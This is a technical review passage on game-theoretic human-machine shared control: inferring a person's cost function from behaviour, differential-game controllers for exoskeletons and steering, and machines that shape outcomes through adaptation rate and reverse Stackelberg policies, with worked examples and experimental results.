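The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated recordings of two players controlling two state variables. With 20 time points from each recording, the estimated costs reproduced the average motion to within 0.2 per cent and the average inputs to within 6 per cent. The variances were off by 11 and 14 per cent. With 100 time points, the errors in the variances fell to between 1 and 2 per cent, and adding more time points did not reduce them further. The researchers suggest that more recordings would. The calculation took between 1.4 and 16.8 seconds, depending on the number of time points.

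These results probably don't carry over to steering. The method finds a unique answer (up to scale) only if each partner can act directly on every state variable. The simulated players could, because each had two inputs for two variables, but a driver has one steering wheel for position, heading and their rates of change. The simulated players also followed their equilibrium policies exactly, and both wanted to bring the same state to zero, though with different priorities.

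Errors in the measurements are harder to deal with. Inga and colleagues added noise to the recorded states and inputs of the ball and beam. When the noise was about 3 per cent as large as the signal, the estimated cost functions reproduced the inputs of a feedback Nash equilibrium to within 3 per cent of their largest value. The error rose to 38 per cent at about 10 per cent noise, and to almost 100 per cent at about 18 per cent noise.

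Estimated costs can be wrong even when they reproduce the motion well. With no noise, the method gave one player a weight of −0.375 for the tilt of the beam when the true weight was 1. The negative weight implies that the player liked tilting the beam. The estimated costs still reproduced the motion to within about 1 per cent, probably because this weight had little effect on it.

Human movement also becomes more variable as people use more force. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to noise that grows with the state and the inputs. This noise does change the equilibrium. The effort weight $R_{ii}$ in the formula for the gains becomes $R_{ii} + D_i^\top P_i D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much noise partner $i$'s own input creates. A person whose hand becomes unsteady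 under load has a good reason to push gently, and a method that ignored this noise would attribute their caution to a dislike of effort. The paper's method returns the whole solution set instead of choosing one answer, which is sensible because a single answer could be very misleading.

### Inferring a goal while changing the behaviour

In practice, a machine may have to act on its estimate of the person's goal while still improving that estimate. Each change to the machine's policy also changes what the person does, and therefore the data the machine learns from. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its formulation of the problem. The method does not restrict how the two partners' rewards are related.

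The method has one loop inside another. Let $\theta_m$ and $\theta_h$ be the numbers that define reward functions for the machine and the human, and let $\pi_{\theta_m,\theta_h}$ be the pair of policies that results when both partners pursue those rewards. The inner loop takes recordings of the human interacting with the current machine and looks for the human reward that makes them most likely:

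$$\theta_h^*(\theta_m) = \arg\min_{\theta_h} \Big[ -\sum_{k} \ln \pi_{\theta_m,\theta_h}(u_k \mid x_k) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_h\|^2 \Big]$$

The last term favours simpler rewards. The outer loop then adjusts $\theta_m$ so that the resulting policies earn as much of the machine's true reward as possible, and the machine interacts with the human again. To find the direction of the adjustment, the method shifts all the parameters at once by random amounts, then shifts them the opposite way, and compares the results. This takes much less computation than calculating exact second derivatives.

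One of the tests was a simulated crosswalk. A robot and a human had to reach destinations on crossing paths, and both lost reward if they collided. The robot was also supposed to respect the human's right of way. The researchers compared their method with four others:

| Method | Robot's total reward | Human's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards known in advance | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| Learns from demonstrations of both partners pursuing their true rewards | −20.6 | −13.5 |
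| Bi-level method | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| Assumes both have the same reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |
| Ignores the partners' influence on each other | −101.5 | −41.4 |

The bi-level method came close to the result with known rewards, while the method that treated the human as a teammate with identical interests did badly. The comparison is a little unfair to the teammate method, which learned from encounters with a robot that was still using its random initial reward. However, inferring a person's goal from how they behaved around an earlier version of the machine is a realistic mistake.

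The scores come from pairing the robot's policy with its learned model of the human and judging both by the true rewards. They show that the model behaved much as the simulated human would, but they don't measure how the robot would fare with a person. Learning at a real crosswalk could also be a problem. The robot and the modeled human rarely collided at first, because both moved at random. They collided more often once they began heading for their destinations, and only later learned to avoid each other. The policies became reliable after about 100 rounds of learning, each with new encounters. The method also requires the machine to observe everything relevant, and it assumes that the human adopts a best policy for their true reward each time the robot's policy changes.

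### Choosing from a list of goals

Inference is easier when the person has one of a few known goals, such as reaching for one of three objects. The machine can then keep a probability for each goal and update it after every action. Ghose and colleagues give each goal $g$ a bank of policies that a person might use to achieve it, and average them into a single prediction $\bar\pi_g$. When the person takes action $a$ in state $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

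$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{\bar\pi_g(a \mid x)\; b_{\text{old}}(g)}{\sum_{g'} \bar\pi_{g'}(a \mid x)\; b_{\text{old}}(g')}$$

Suppose someone is making a salad, a stew or a pasta sauce, each equally likely at the start. They fetch a tomato next with probability 0.5 if they are making salad, 0.6 if stew and 0.7 if pasta sauce. Once the tomato is on the counter, they put it in the container that matches the dish (the bowl for salad, the pan for stew, the blender for pasta sauce) with probability 0.9, and in each of the other two with probability 0.05.

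| Observed action | Salad | Stew | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fetches a tomato | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Puts it in the pan | 4% | 90% | 6% |

Fetching the tomato reveals almost nothing, and putting it in the pan nearly settles the matter. Ghose and colleagues call a state like the one with the tomato on the counter a *critical decision point*. They measure how informative a state is by adding up the disagreement between the predictions for each pair of goals:

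$$M(x) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid x),\; \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$D$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. If $D$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, $M$ is 0.4 before the person fetches anything and 2.55 when the tomato is on the counter. The maximum for three goals is 3.

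A robot can wait for the person to reach such a state or try to bring it about. Before each move, the robot imagines several rounds of its own actions and the person's likely replies, and scores each possible future by

$$J = \lambda_1 C - \lambda_2 M$$

where $C$ is the cost of the future for the task and the two $\lambda$s weigh progress against information. It takes the first step towards the future with the lowest score, watches what the person does and plans again. (The published formula adds $M$, but the researchers describe high disagreement as desirable, so it has to lower the score.)

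In the cooking task, the robot and a simulated human took turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The robot favoured actions that many recipes had in common, such as fetching a spoon. These actions were rarely wasted, and they left the human to make the choices that distinguished one recipe from another. The planner looked four actions ahead and measured information by how much a neural network's estimate of the goal would change.

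The pair averaged only 0.7 extra steps per recipe, compared with 7.0 when the robot sought as much information as possible and 11.0 when it inferred the goal without trying to influence the human. The first pair's robot typically kept guessing wrong until around the middle of a recipe, so much of its success must have come from choosing actions that were useful whatever the goal was.

A hide-and-seek experiment tested the same idea with a partner whose goal opposed the seeker's. The hider followed one of six to eight secret routes, and the seeker saw the hider only occasionally. The seeker showed itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider faster than two simpler seekers in all four simulated environments. With physical robots, it took 27 time steps on average, 39 fewer than a seeker that explored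 at random and 24 fewer than one that just approached the hider.

### Goals that are missing, changing or disguised

Ghose and colleagues list the assumptions behind these results but don't test them. The partners were simulated, except in the physical demonstrations, where one of the researchers acted as the partner. Some of the assumptions fail in predictable ways.

**The method assumes that the list of goals is complete.** If the person in the example is making a tomato smoothie, which isn't on the list, they put the tomato in the blender and the robot assigns a 92 per cent probability to pasta. The probabilities don't reveal the error, just as they don't when a policy is missing from the bank. Drivers can take many different lines through a bend, so a steering assistant would need either a very long list or a continuous cost function, with the ambiguity that brings.

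If the machine assumes that the person's goal stays the same, old evidence slows its adjustment when the goal changes. The same happens when the person's level of reasoning changes. Using only recent data helps, and one wrist exoskeleton does this by estimating its user's cost function over a rolling window. For linear-quadratic games, *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) lets the cost functions vary over time and derives limits on the likely error when there are few recordings.

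In the cooking task, the partners took turns, and neither could wait or repeat an action, so when the robot used up the general actions, the human had to do something specific. In a real kitchen, the person could stand back until the robot had finished. On a steering wheel, both partners act all the time, and the person's torque is partly a reaction to the machine's torque at that moment. The machine has to separate that reaction from the person's own intention, which is the inverse game problem again.

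Inverse games assume that the person has finished adapting, so that the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium, but people approach equilibria slowly. When the partners in the two-target example learned in small steps, the object was at 0.759 after ten steps and the person's push was only 0.013. A machine that knew the effort weight and treated this as an equilibrium would estimate the person's target as 0.760 and infer that the person was almost perfectly satisfied, although their true target was 0.6.

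Inferring the person's goal this way assumes that they don't mislead the machine. The hider in the game always resumed its secret route once it believed that nobody was watching. A hider who knew how the seeker worked could turn the wrong way at a critical decision point, where a single false move does the most damage to the seeker's estimate. In shared control, people have a milder reason to mislead. Suppose the machine in the two-target example estimates the person's target and then holds the object halfway between that target and its own. If the person wants the object at 0.6 and pulls honestly, it ends up at 0.8, but if they pull for a while as if their target were 0.2, it ends up at 0.6. The pretence takes effort only until the machine's estimate is fixed. The person may not even intend to deceive the machine, and may simply have noticed that it gives way when they pull harder than they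 really want to.

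## Controllers that solve a game with the person

When a person and a machine are pushing on the same object, an estimate of the person's cost function is useful only if the machine can turn it into a force almost immediately. A *differential-game controller* does this by treating the estimate as the person's true cost function. It solves the resulting game for a Nash equilibrium, applies the machine's part of the solution, updates the estimate and repeats the process.

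Several of these controllers build on the one in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019). *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019) describes how it works. A person holds a handle at the end of a robot arm and moves it to a known target. The state is the hand's speed and its distance from the target. Earlier robots tended either to overpower the person, which could injure them, or to give way easily, which let errors grow. The new controller adjusts its effort to what the person is doing.

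### Estimating the person's gains from the motion

The robot estimates how strongly the person corrects errors from the difference between the predicted and actual motion. In the one-variable steering example, the car's sideways speed is the sum of the two inputs. If the car is half a metre from the line, the machine's gain is 1 and its estimate of the person's gain is 0.4, it predicts that the car will return at 0.7 metres per second. If the car returns at 1 metre per second instead, the person must be contributing 0.5 metres per second rather than the predicted 0.2, so the person's gain is 1. As before, two gains of 1 imply that the person's weight is 3.

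Real measurements are noisy, so a practical controller moves its estimate only part of the way at each step. It learns less about the person as the pair performs the task better, and it learns nothing when the car is exactly on the line, because the person would then do nothing, whatever their gain.

According to Drnach and Ting, the robot increases its effort when the person's control is too weak to complete the movement. It can also make the person work harder by tolerating some error, or challenge them by pushing the handle away from the target. Li and colleagues simulated people whose control changed slowly, as if they were recovering strength, and people whose control varied a lot. In experiments with healthy people, the robot gave more help to those who were too weak to complete the reach, and moved from assisting to competing as they improved. Imperial College London's *Imperial experts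 create robot helper to understand and respond to human movement* names rehabilitation and shared driving as the next applications.

### Sharing out a fixed total

A machine that knows the person's weight still needs a rule for choosing its own. One simple rule keeps the sum of the two weights constant:

$$q_h + q_m = C$$

If the person cares less about the error, the machine cares more. With $C = 6$ in the steering example, the rule gives these equilibria:

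| Person's weight | Machine's weight | Person's gain | Machine's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | −0.18 | 2.83 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.23 | 2.01 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.01 | 0.23 | 2.25 |
| 7 | −1 | 2.83 | −0.18 | 2.65 |

The same formula produces help, equal sharing and resistance. When the person is very determined, the machine's weight becomes negative and the machine pushes the car away from the line. This resistance might suit a patient who needs a challenge.

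The table also shows that the combined gain, which sets how quickly the car returns to the line, is lowest when the two partners place equal weight on tracking. A person who eases off from an equal split therefore gets better tracking for less work.

*Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021), a master's thesis, found this effect in an experiment. Eighteen people turned a motorised steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target, alone and with two versions of a game-based controller. One version kept the total weight fixed. In the other, the machine's weight rose and fell with the person's.

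| | Alone | Fixed total | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median steering error | 7.45° | 5.55° | 6.47° |
| Person's share, estimated by the machine | – | −1.03 | −0.28 |
| Person's share, from a questionnaire | – | −0.21 | 0.19 |

A share of 1 means the person does everything, 0 means an equal split, and −1 means the machine does everything. The fixed total gave the best tracking, but people contributed less, and some contributed even less as the trials went on. Flipse recommends matching when people should stay involved, although it offers less protection if the person is not skilled enough.

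The estimated share of −1.03 is below the cooperative range, which implies that in a typical trial the person was working slightly against the machine. But people reported that their share was not much less than half. The estimate was probably too low, and Flipse identifies a fault that could have caused this. Once the person's estimated weight falls below zero, as in the top row of the steering table, the machine increases its gain, and the errors it learns from become too small for it to correct its estimate.

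The fixed total also extends to more than two partners. *A Framework for Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction Based on N-Player Game Theory* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) simulated two people and a robot carrying an object. The three partners' weights added up to 300. Each person's weight varied at random between 50 and 100, and the robot's weight made up the rest. The object's motion depends only on the sum of the forces, so the controller uses sensors to measure each person's force separately. The study did not test the controller with people.

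### Planning a second and a half ahead

These controllers solve a game that lasts forever, but people plan their movements only a short way ahead. Such a game also requires that nobody has to make an effort once the error is zero, but a person holding up a weight has to keep making an effort.

*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes a controller that repeatedly solves a short game. The researchers built it into a wrist exoskeleton carrying a one-kilogram load. The person bends their wrist up and down to keep a cursor on a moving path, and both partners have access to the next 1.5 seconds of the path.

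Let $e$ be the difference between the actual and desired wrist angle, and $\dot e$ the difference in speed. The model assumes that the person minimises

$$J_h = \frac{1}{2}\int_t^{t+1.5} \big(\theta_1 e^2 + \theta_2 \dot e^2 + u_h^2\big)\, d\tau$$

and the machine minimises

$$J_m = \frac{1}{2}\int_t^{t+1.5} \big(30\, e^2 + 0.1\, \dot e^2 + (1.5-\lambda)\, u_m^2 + (0.5+\lambda)\, u_h^2\big)\, d\tau$$

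The unknown weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ describe how much the person cares about errors in position and speed. The person's effort has a fixed weight of 1, which sets the scale for the other two. The assistance parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how the machine weighs its own effort against the person's. Both partners have the same target path, so their goals can differ only in how closely to follow it and who should do the work.

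The person's cost function omits the machine's effort because the researchers see no reason why people would try to reduce an exoskeleton's effort. If people do care about it, the estimates of the other weights in their cost function can be wrong, as in the steering example.

In the game, the deviation changes according to

$$\dot\xi = A\xi + B\,(u_h + u_m - u_d)$$

where $\xi$ contains $e$ and $\dot e$, and $u_d$ is the torque needed to stay on the path. Even with no deviation, the partners must supply $u_d$ between them to hold up the load and move it. How they divide it tells the machine something about the person, so the machine can keep learning when the tracking is perfect.

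Every hundredth of a second, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the person's torque from the motion of the exoskeleton, using standard tables of body proportions to estimate the mass and length of the hand.
2. It looks back over the last 0.25 seconds. For a candidate pair of weights, it solves the game at each moment in that window and predicts the torque the person would have applied.
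3. It compares the prediction with the calculated torque. It tries at most six candidates, starting from its previous estimate, and keeps the best.
4. It solves the game for the next 1.5 seconds using that estimate, and applies only the first value of its own torque.

The controller solves the game by working backwards from the end of the 1.5 seconds through time-varying coupled Riccati equations. This gives each partner a policy with two parts, one that carries the load and one that corrects deviations. The researchers stop the search after six candidates because a closer fit might mostly capture noise, and new data arrive a moment later. They also limit the machine's torque to 2 newton metres for safety.

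An earlier paper, *A Finite-Horizon Inverse Differential Game Approach for Optimal Trajectory-Tracking Assistance*, introduced this approach for a user moving a load along a target path. *Game-Theoretic Interaction Control for Assistive Exoskeletons* tested the estimator on a simulated exoskeleton with two joints, but its experiments with people used only one joint.

### What the assistance parameter does

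Raising $\lambda$ reduces the weight on the machine's own effort and increases the weight on the person's. The machine can't change the torque the person is applying at that instant, but if it corrects a deviation sooner, the person has less to correct later. Giving weight to the person's effort therefore favors stronger action by the machine.

The steering example shows how large the effect can be. Let both partners give deviation a weight of 3, and let the machine's effort weights vary with $\lambda$ as in the exoskeleton:

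| $\lambda$ | Weight on machine's effort | Weight on person's effort | Person's gain | Machine's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 2.13 |

Most of the shift comes from reducing the weight on the machine's effort. With that weight at 0.5 and no weight on the person's effort, the machine's gain would still be 1.86.

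Earlier controllers each used a single setting. According to the 2026 paper, the controller of Li and colleagues corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, and the one in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, which Musić and Hirche designed for following a moving target, corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. An adjustable setting would let a therapist begin with a lot of help and gradually withdraw it.

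### Three experiments with a wrist exoskeleton

The first experiment tested whether the estimator could detect that a person was taking part. Ten people tracked the target for a minute and relaxed for a minute, in both orders, with $\lambda$ at 0.5. While they were active, the estimate of $\theta_1$ rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds. When they relaxed, it fell quickly and stayed low. The estimate of $\theta_2$ did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the researchers used only $\theta_1$ after that.

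This is a fairly easy test, because the screen displayed an instruction to relax and stopped showing the target. A machine that only measured the person's torque could also have distinguished the two conditions.

In the second experiment, 20 other people alternated between one-minute trials without assistance and two-minute trials with it, again with $\lambda$ at 0.5. Nobody told them how much to contribute. In a typical participant, the estimated weight settled in about 20 seconds. Differences between people accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the settled values, and differences between one person's own trials for the other 26 per cent, so each person worked with the machine in a fairly consistent way. The estimated weight had a correlation of 0.69 with the torque they applied.

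With assistance, people applied less torque, showed less muscle activity, and tracked the target more accurately. Their accuracy did not change significantly from the first assisted trial to the last, but the correlation between their torque and the machine's rose. The researchers call this correlation the *coordination index* and interpret its rise as a sign that people were learning to understand the machine.

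The experiment compared the controller only with no assistance. A much simpler motor that carried a fixed share of the load would also have saved effort, and might have improved tracking. The experiment therefore shows that the controller helps people, but not how much of that help comes from solving a game.

A settling time of 15 to 20 seconds is reasonable for rehabilitation exercises, where the same task continues for minutes, but it would be too long for learning what a driver wants during a single lane change. It is also hard to tell how much of that time the algorithm needs and how much the person spends adapting.

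The third experiment tested whether $\lambda$ could change what people did. The same 20 people completed two trials at each of four settings (0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) in random order. Human torque fell with every increase in $\lambda$, and the machine's torque rose. The muscle that lifts the hand also became less active. People did not stiffen their wrists by tensing opposing muscles, which would have hidden some of their effort.

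Position errors did not differ significantly between any two settings, although the test could have missed a modest difference. The machine apparently made up for most of what people stopped doing.

The coordination index was highest at 0.5 and 0.7, where the partners shared the load more evenly. The researchers suggest that control was better balanced there, but there may be a simpler explanation. Both partners were holding up the same load along the same path, so their torques would tend to rise and fall together even if neither understood the other. When one partner contributes very little, random variation makes up more of its torque and weakens the correlation.

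At settings below 1, people who contributed more than average at one setting tended to do so at the others, but this pattern disappeared at 1. The researchers attribute this to the machine taking the lead and people becoming more passive, which left less room for individual differences. This is a drawback for personalized assistance, because the setting that saves the most effort also gives the machine the least information about its user.

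### Do people play the game?

The researchers conclude that human behaviour in these interactions is controlled "in game theory like manner". People did adjust to the machine's cost function in the direction the game predicts, and they kept contributing when the machine could have done most of the work. But many simpler explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, someone who ignored the machine's goal and just corrected the errors they noticed would also push less when there was less to correct. Chackochan and Sanguineti found that, in human pairs, people who can only feel their partner through a spring often act much as if the partner were not there.

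The estimated weights are a more demanding test. If people had a fixed cost function and played the Nash equilibrium, their torque would fall as $\lambda$ rose, but the estimate of $\theta_1$ would stay the same, as the person's weight does in the steering example. In the experiment, the estimate also fell, although the difference between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ was not significant. People apparently reduced their torque more than a player with a fixed cost function would.

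In the steering example, a person with a weight of 3 should lower their gain to 0.62 when $\lambda$ is 1. If they lowered it to 0.4 instead while the machine's gain was 2.13, the machine would infer a weight of 1.86. Either the person cares less about accuracy when they get more help, or they are not playing the equilibrium the machine computed, but the estimates can't show which. Musić and Hirche cite a 2018 experiment by Inga and colleagues in which people's cost functions also changed between manual and shared control. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring costs, which was to predict how a person would respond to a machine they had not yet used.

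The researchers call the settled behaviour an "apparent" Nash equilibrium because it depends on the cost function they assumed. When Musić and Hirche tested their controller on a haptic device, the gains settled, and they concluded that the partners had found an equilibrium. Steady gains show that the partners have stopped changing, but not that each is making a best response. Musić and Hirche say it is unclear whether people adopt Nash solutions in such tasks.

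The model also predicted the person's torque fairly inaccurately. The typical error was about 0.3 newton metres, mostly because the predictions were too low. This is a large error, since holding the loaded exoskeleton level takes about 1.06 newton metres, not counting the weight of the hand. The researchers suggest that the model underestimates people's corrections because it leaves out the random variation in human movement.

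A better test would estimate each person's weights at one setting of $\lambda$ and use them to predict that person's torque at another. If the predictions were more accurate than those of a model that left out the machine, that would be good evidence that people take the machine's policy into account. The test would also need more varied participants, since all 30 in this study were healthy, right-handed young adults, with an average age of about 23 in each group. The researchers note that muscle spasms after a stroke could complicate the interaction.

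In all the experiments, the person and the machine had the same target path. The controller needs to know the person's path in advance or get it from another method. Otherwise it could misjudge the person's behaviour, as the steering example shows. If both partners have a gain of 1 but the person wants to drive half a metre to the left of the machine's line, the car settles halfway between the two lines, with the person pushing left and the machine pushing right. A controller that uses the machine's line as the target for both partners infers that the person has a gain of −1 and a weight of −1. Because the two weights must add up to 6, it raises the machine's weight from 3 to 7 and pulls harder towards the machine's line. The exoskeleton's estimator doesn't allow negative weights, so the exoskeleton could treat such a person as passive and take over more of the work.

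## Steering the outcome without inferring the person's goals

Chasnov and colleagues avoided the problem of wrong estimates by building a machine that never estimates the person's cost function. It observes what the person does and changes how it reacts. The people in their experiments tried to minimise their own cost throughout, but the outcome depended on how the machine adapted, and one method led to the best outcome for the machine. The work appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, two years after the preprint.

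### One game, several outcomes

The person moves a cursor sideways, which sets a number $h$ between −1 at the left edge of the screen and 1 at the right edge. The machine sets a number $m$. Their costs are

$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

The coefficients are awkward fractions because the researchers first chose where the possible outcomes should lie, far enough apart to distinguish, and then solved for the coefficients. The person's cost is lowest at $(h, m) = (0.1, 0.7)$ and the machine's at $(0, 0)$.

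With $m$ fixed, the slope of the person's cost is $h - m/3 + 2/15$, so the person's best response is $h = m/3 - 2/15$. The machine's best response is $m = h$. At the Nash equilibrium both equations hold, which gives $\tfrac{2}{3}h = -\tfrac{2}{15}$, so both actions are −0.2.

If the person leads, they know that the machine will match whatever they do. Substituting $m = h$ into their cost gives

$$c_H(h, h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

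This is lowest at $h = 0.2$, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2). The person's cost is lower there than at the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's cost is the same at both.

The same calculation works for any machine policy of the form $m = Lh$. The person's best choice is then

$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}$$

| Machine's policy | Person's best $h$ | Resulting $m$ |
|---|---|---|
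| Stay at −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stay at 0 | −0.133 | 0 |
| $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ | 0 | 0 |
| $m = h$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $m = 1.35h$ | 0.276 | 0.373 |

The person's cost function is the same in every row, so a machine can choose among these outcomes by choosing its policy, as long as the person finds their best response.

### Changing the speed of adaptation

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its own cost, 60 times a second:

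$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(m - h)$$

Each step moves $m$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $h$, so the machine follows the person's hand with a delay. The researchers tested seven adaptation rates. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine stayed at −0.2, and at $\alpha = 1$ it copied the hand immediately. At 0.003, the slowest nonzero rate, the machine took almost four seconds to close half the gap.

Twenty people recruited online did two 40-second trials at each rate, in random order. They tried to keep a bar showing their current cost as small as possible. The program reversed left and right in some trials so that people couldn't memorise a position.

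People's typical position was close to −0.2 at the slowest rate and close to 0.2 at the fastest. Neither differed significantly from the predicted equilibrium. The slowest rate is the weaker test, because the machine was already at its Nash action and the person only had to respond to it.

The machine's speed should not affect the outcome if both partners use ordinary gradient descent. They can settle only where the slope of each partner's cost is zero with the other's action held fixed, which is the Nash equilibrium at any speed. Because speed did matter, the people must have been doing something else. In the simulation that Chasnov and colleagues used to reproduce the results, the person moves the cursor slightly, waits while the machine takes several steps, and then compares the costs. If the machine hardly moves in that time, the person learns how their cost changes with $m$ fixed. If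 it follows quickly, the comparison includes its reaction, and the person acts as a leader without needing to know that the machine exists.

A short calculation suggests what happens at speeds in between. If the machine covers a share $s$ of each small test movement before the person judges the result, the person settles at

$$h = \frac{11s - 5}{25 + 5s}$$

This gives −0.2 when $s = 0$ and 0.2 when $s = 1$. It gives zero, the machine's optimum, when $s = 5/11$. A machine could therefore get the result it is designed for just by reacting at the right speed.

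In the two-target example, making the machine respond faster would stop most of the pushing against each other. If the person learns that the machine responds to every push, they reach the outcome in which the person leads, and both push much less. But a motor that reacts instantly to a person's hand can be unstable or unpleasant to hold. The experiment had no forces, so it doesn't show how fast a steering assistant could safely respond.

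### What the person can see

The result also depends on what the person knows about their own cost. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two displays in a larger game where the person and the machine each controlled two numbers. Two groups of 30 people played it in 25-second trials, with five adaptation rates from 0 to 1.

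The first group saw a circle whose size represented their current cost. The second saw a small heat map around the cursor, a grid of 49 dots in which a lighter dot meant a lower cost. Each dot showed what the person's cost would be if they moved there and the machine stayed where it was.

With the circle, people were again near the Nash equilibrium at slow rates and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at fast ones. At the middle rate of 0.01, they were roughly halfway between the two. The machine's optimum lay there in this game too, and its cost was close to zero, consistent with the calculation for intermediate speeds.

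The heat map moved people's choices towards the Nash equilibrium. At the middle rate, this extra information also raised their cost. The map leaves out the machine's reaction, so it points towards the best response to a machine that stays still. Following the map seems to work in the short run when the machine reacts slowly. When the machine reacts quickly, the colour under the cursor doesn't change as people would expect from the map, and Isa and colleagues think people then pay more attention to their current cost.

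Part of the difference may be an artifact of how often the program took samples. It took 60 a second with the circle and 24 with the heat map, and in the published algorithm the machine takes one step per sample. If the experiment ran this way, the machine was two and a half times slower with the heat map at the same nominal rate, which would also push people towards the Nash equilibrium at intermediate rates.

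In shared control, a display could show drivers how much effort each steering angle would take if the assistant's torque stayed at its present value. Like the heat map, it might be accurate only for an instant and mislead drivers about what happens next.

### Learning how the person responds

In the second experiment, the machine learned how the person's action changed in response to its own. Economists call such a belief about a partner's reaction a *conjecture*. The machine estimated it from pairs of 20-second trials. In the first trial it played $m = Lh$, and in the second it added a small constant $\delta$. The estimated slope of the person's response was

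$$\tilde L_H = \frac{h' - h}{m' - m}$$

where the primes mark the second trial.

Suppose that $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. In the first trial the person settles at 0.2 and so does the machine. In the second, the person's best choice is 0.183, which puts the machine at 0.283. The person has moved by −0.017 and the machine by 0.083, so the slope is −0.2. The machine then chooses its best policy for a partner who responds in this way:

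$$L \leftarrow \frac{1 - 2\tilde L_H}{1 - \tilde L_H}$$

This raises $L$ to 1.167. But the slope of the person's response depends on the machine's policy. It is 1/3 when the machine stays still whatever the person does, −0.2 under the old policy, and about −0.35 at $L = 1.167$. The machine therefore has to measure the slope again after each change. Further updates raise $L$ to 1.257, then 1.303, and eventually about 1.35, with the remaining distance roughly halving each time.

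The end point is a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. Each partner has a conjecture about how the other will react and follows the best policy given that conjecture, and both conjectures are correct. In this game the equilibrium is at about (0.276, 0.373), with slopes of 1.35 for the machine and −0.54 for the person. The bank of policies that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues use has a different end point, the Nash equilibrium, which they treat as the limit of unlimited reasoning because each level responds to a fixed policy.

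A new group of 20 people went through ten rounds of this. Neither partner's final slope differed significantly from the predicted one. Their positions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the new one but stopped significantly short of it. The method requires the machine to measure very small movements. In the example, the person's shift of 0.017 is less than 1 per cent of the screen's width.

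The machine did worse as its conjecture improved. At the new equilibrium, its cost was about twice as high as at the start, and the person's was lower. In each round, the machine chooses the best policy for the person's current response, but the person then responds to the new policy. To benefit, the machine has to account for how the person will respond.

### Making the machine's optimum the person's best choice

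In the third experiment, the machine steered the outcome without inferring the person's goals. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action. In a *reverse Stackelberg* game, also called an inverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy. *Single-Stage Causal Incentive Design via Optimal Interventions* describes this as declaring a mapping from the follower's possible decisions to the leader's. The follower then chooses, knowing or discovering how the leader will respond to each choice. If the leader can find a policy that makes its own optimum the follower's best choice, that optimum is the *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*.

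Here the machine's optimum is (0, 0), and the policy that achieves it is $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$. Putting this into the person's cost function gives a linear term of

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22}{75}\cdot\tfrac{5}{11}\right)h = 0$$

so what is left is

$$c_H\!\left(h, \tfrac{5}{11}h\right) \approx 0.397\,h^2 + 0.096$$

This is lowest at $h = 0$. If the machine stayed at zero, the person could lower their cost by moving left, at a rate of 2/15 per unit. But with this policy, moving left also lowers $m$, which raises the person's cost at the same rate. The two effects also cancel when the person moves right, and the squared term raises the cost of moving in either direction.

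The machine found this policy by policy gradient learning with a single parameter, the slope $L$. It again played pairs of trials, now with slightly different slopes, $L$ and $L + \Delta$. It compared its typical cost in the two trials and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered the cost. This method requires the machine's own cost function and the person's current action, but not the person's cost function or an estimate of how they respond.

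Another 20 people took part in ten rounds, starting near the Stackelberg equilibrium, where $L = 1$. By the end, their positions and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum. The final slope $L$ was still significantly above 5/11, or 0.455, probably because ten rounds were too few for it to converge. With exact gradients and the researchers' step size, nine updates would take $L$ from 1 to 0.474, where the person's best choice is already 0.007.

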